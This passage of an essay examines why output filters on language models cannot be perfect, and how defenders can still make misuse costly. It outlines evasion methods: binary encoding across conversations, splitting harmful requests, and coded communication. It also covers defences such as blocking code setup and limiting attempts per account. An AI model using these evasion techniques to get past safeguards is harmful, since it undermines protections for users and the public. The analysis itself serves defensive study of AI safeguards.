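Restricting the model to a few approved answers doesn't solve the problem. If it can say only "yes" and "no", a user can still have it spell out a forbidden answer in binary, one digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations. Users can also ask for harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them, if they know how the parts fit together.

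Glukhov and colleagues give a further reason why filtering is hard when the output is a program. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether it will behave in a forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but detecting malicious software is also hard in practice.

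The assumptions leave some room for a defender. A model that makes mistakes when it applies a code does not satisfy the second step, although Glukhov and colleagues expected models with programming tools to satisfy it before long. The proof also covers only filters that see the answer alone. A filter that also reads the request may see the user explaining the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof would not apply to such a filter, but argue that the filter would still struggle with programs and with requests split between conversations. They did not consider filters that use a model's internal values. Anthropic's 2026 system uses these values and reads the request and answer together.

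The proof also shows only that a phrase could have a hidden meaning, not how likely that is. "You teapot" is an insult in some possible code, but if nothing in the conversation suggests a code, the phrase is almost certainly harmless. A filter can permit it at the risk of an occasional mistake. The proof rules out a perfect filter but doesn't establish how good an imperfect one can be.

### Blocking the unreadable and making misuse costly

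A filter can block a message without decoding it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers learned to block attempts to set up coded communication. This counters the second step of the argument by stopping the user from giving the model a code. Some harmless requests involving codes will also be blocked. Spam filters with the same policy blocked few legitimate emails because so few of them contained disguised words.

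Filters can also be worthwhile even if they don't block everything. Graham calculated that blocking 95% of spam would cut spammers' income by a factor of 20, and blocking 99.5% would cut it by a factor of 200. One spammer charged $22,000 to send an advertisement to 250 million addresses. If filters cut the number of responses by a factor of 100, the service would be worth only $220, probably less than it cost to provide.

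That reasoning carries over to people who use a language model to produce scams or propaganda in bulk. It is weaker for someone who needs a single dangerous answer. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a safeguard. After 14 attempts, the attacker has about a 51% chance of having succeeded at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). If the service closes an account after three blocked attempts, the chance per account is only 14%, and the attacker will need about seven accounts on average. Limiting attempts therefore makes the same safeguard much harder to defeat. How much harder depends on how difficult it is to open another account, which is the problem Gmail had with spammers.

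The first person to find a jailbreak may also do most of the work. Graham noted that a few skilled programmers wrote the tools that many less skilled spammers used. Similarly, a jailbreak that took 100 hours to find can take a minute to copy. Its value to everyone else depends on how long it keeps working. Lowd and Meek's remedy for spam also depended on speed, since they could only "assume (and hope!)" that a filter's owner would retrain it faster than spammers found new words.
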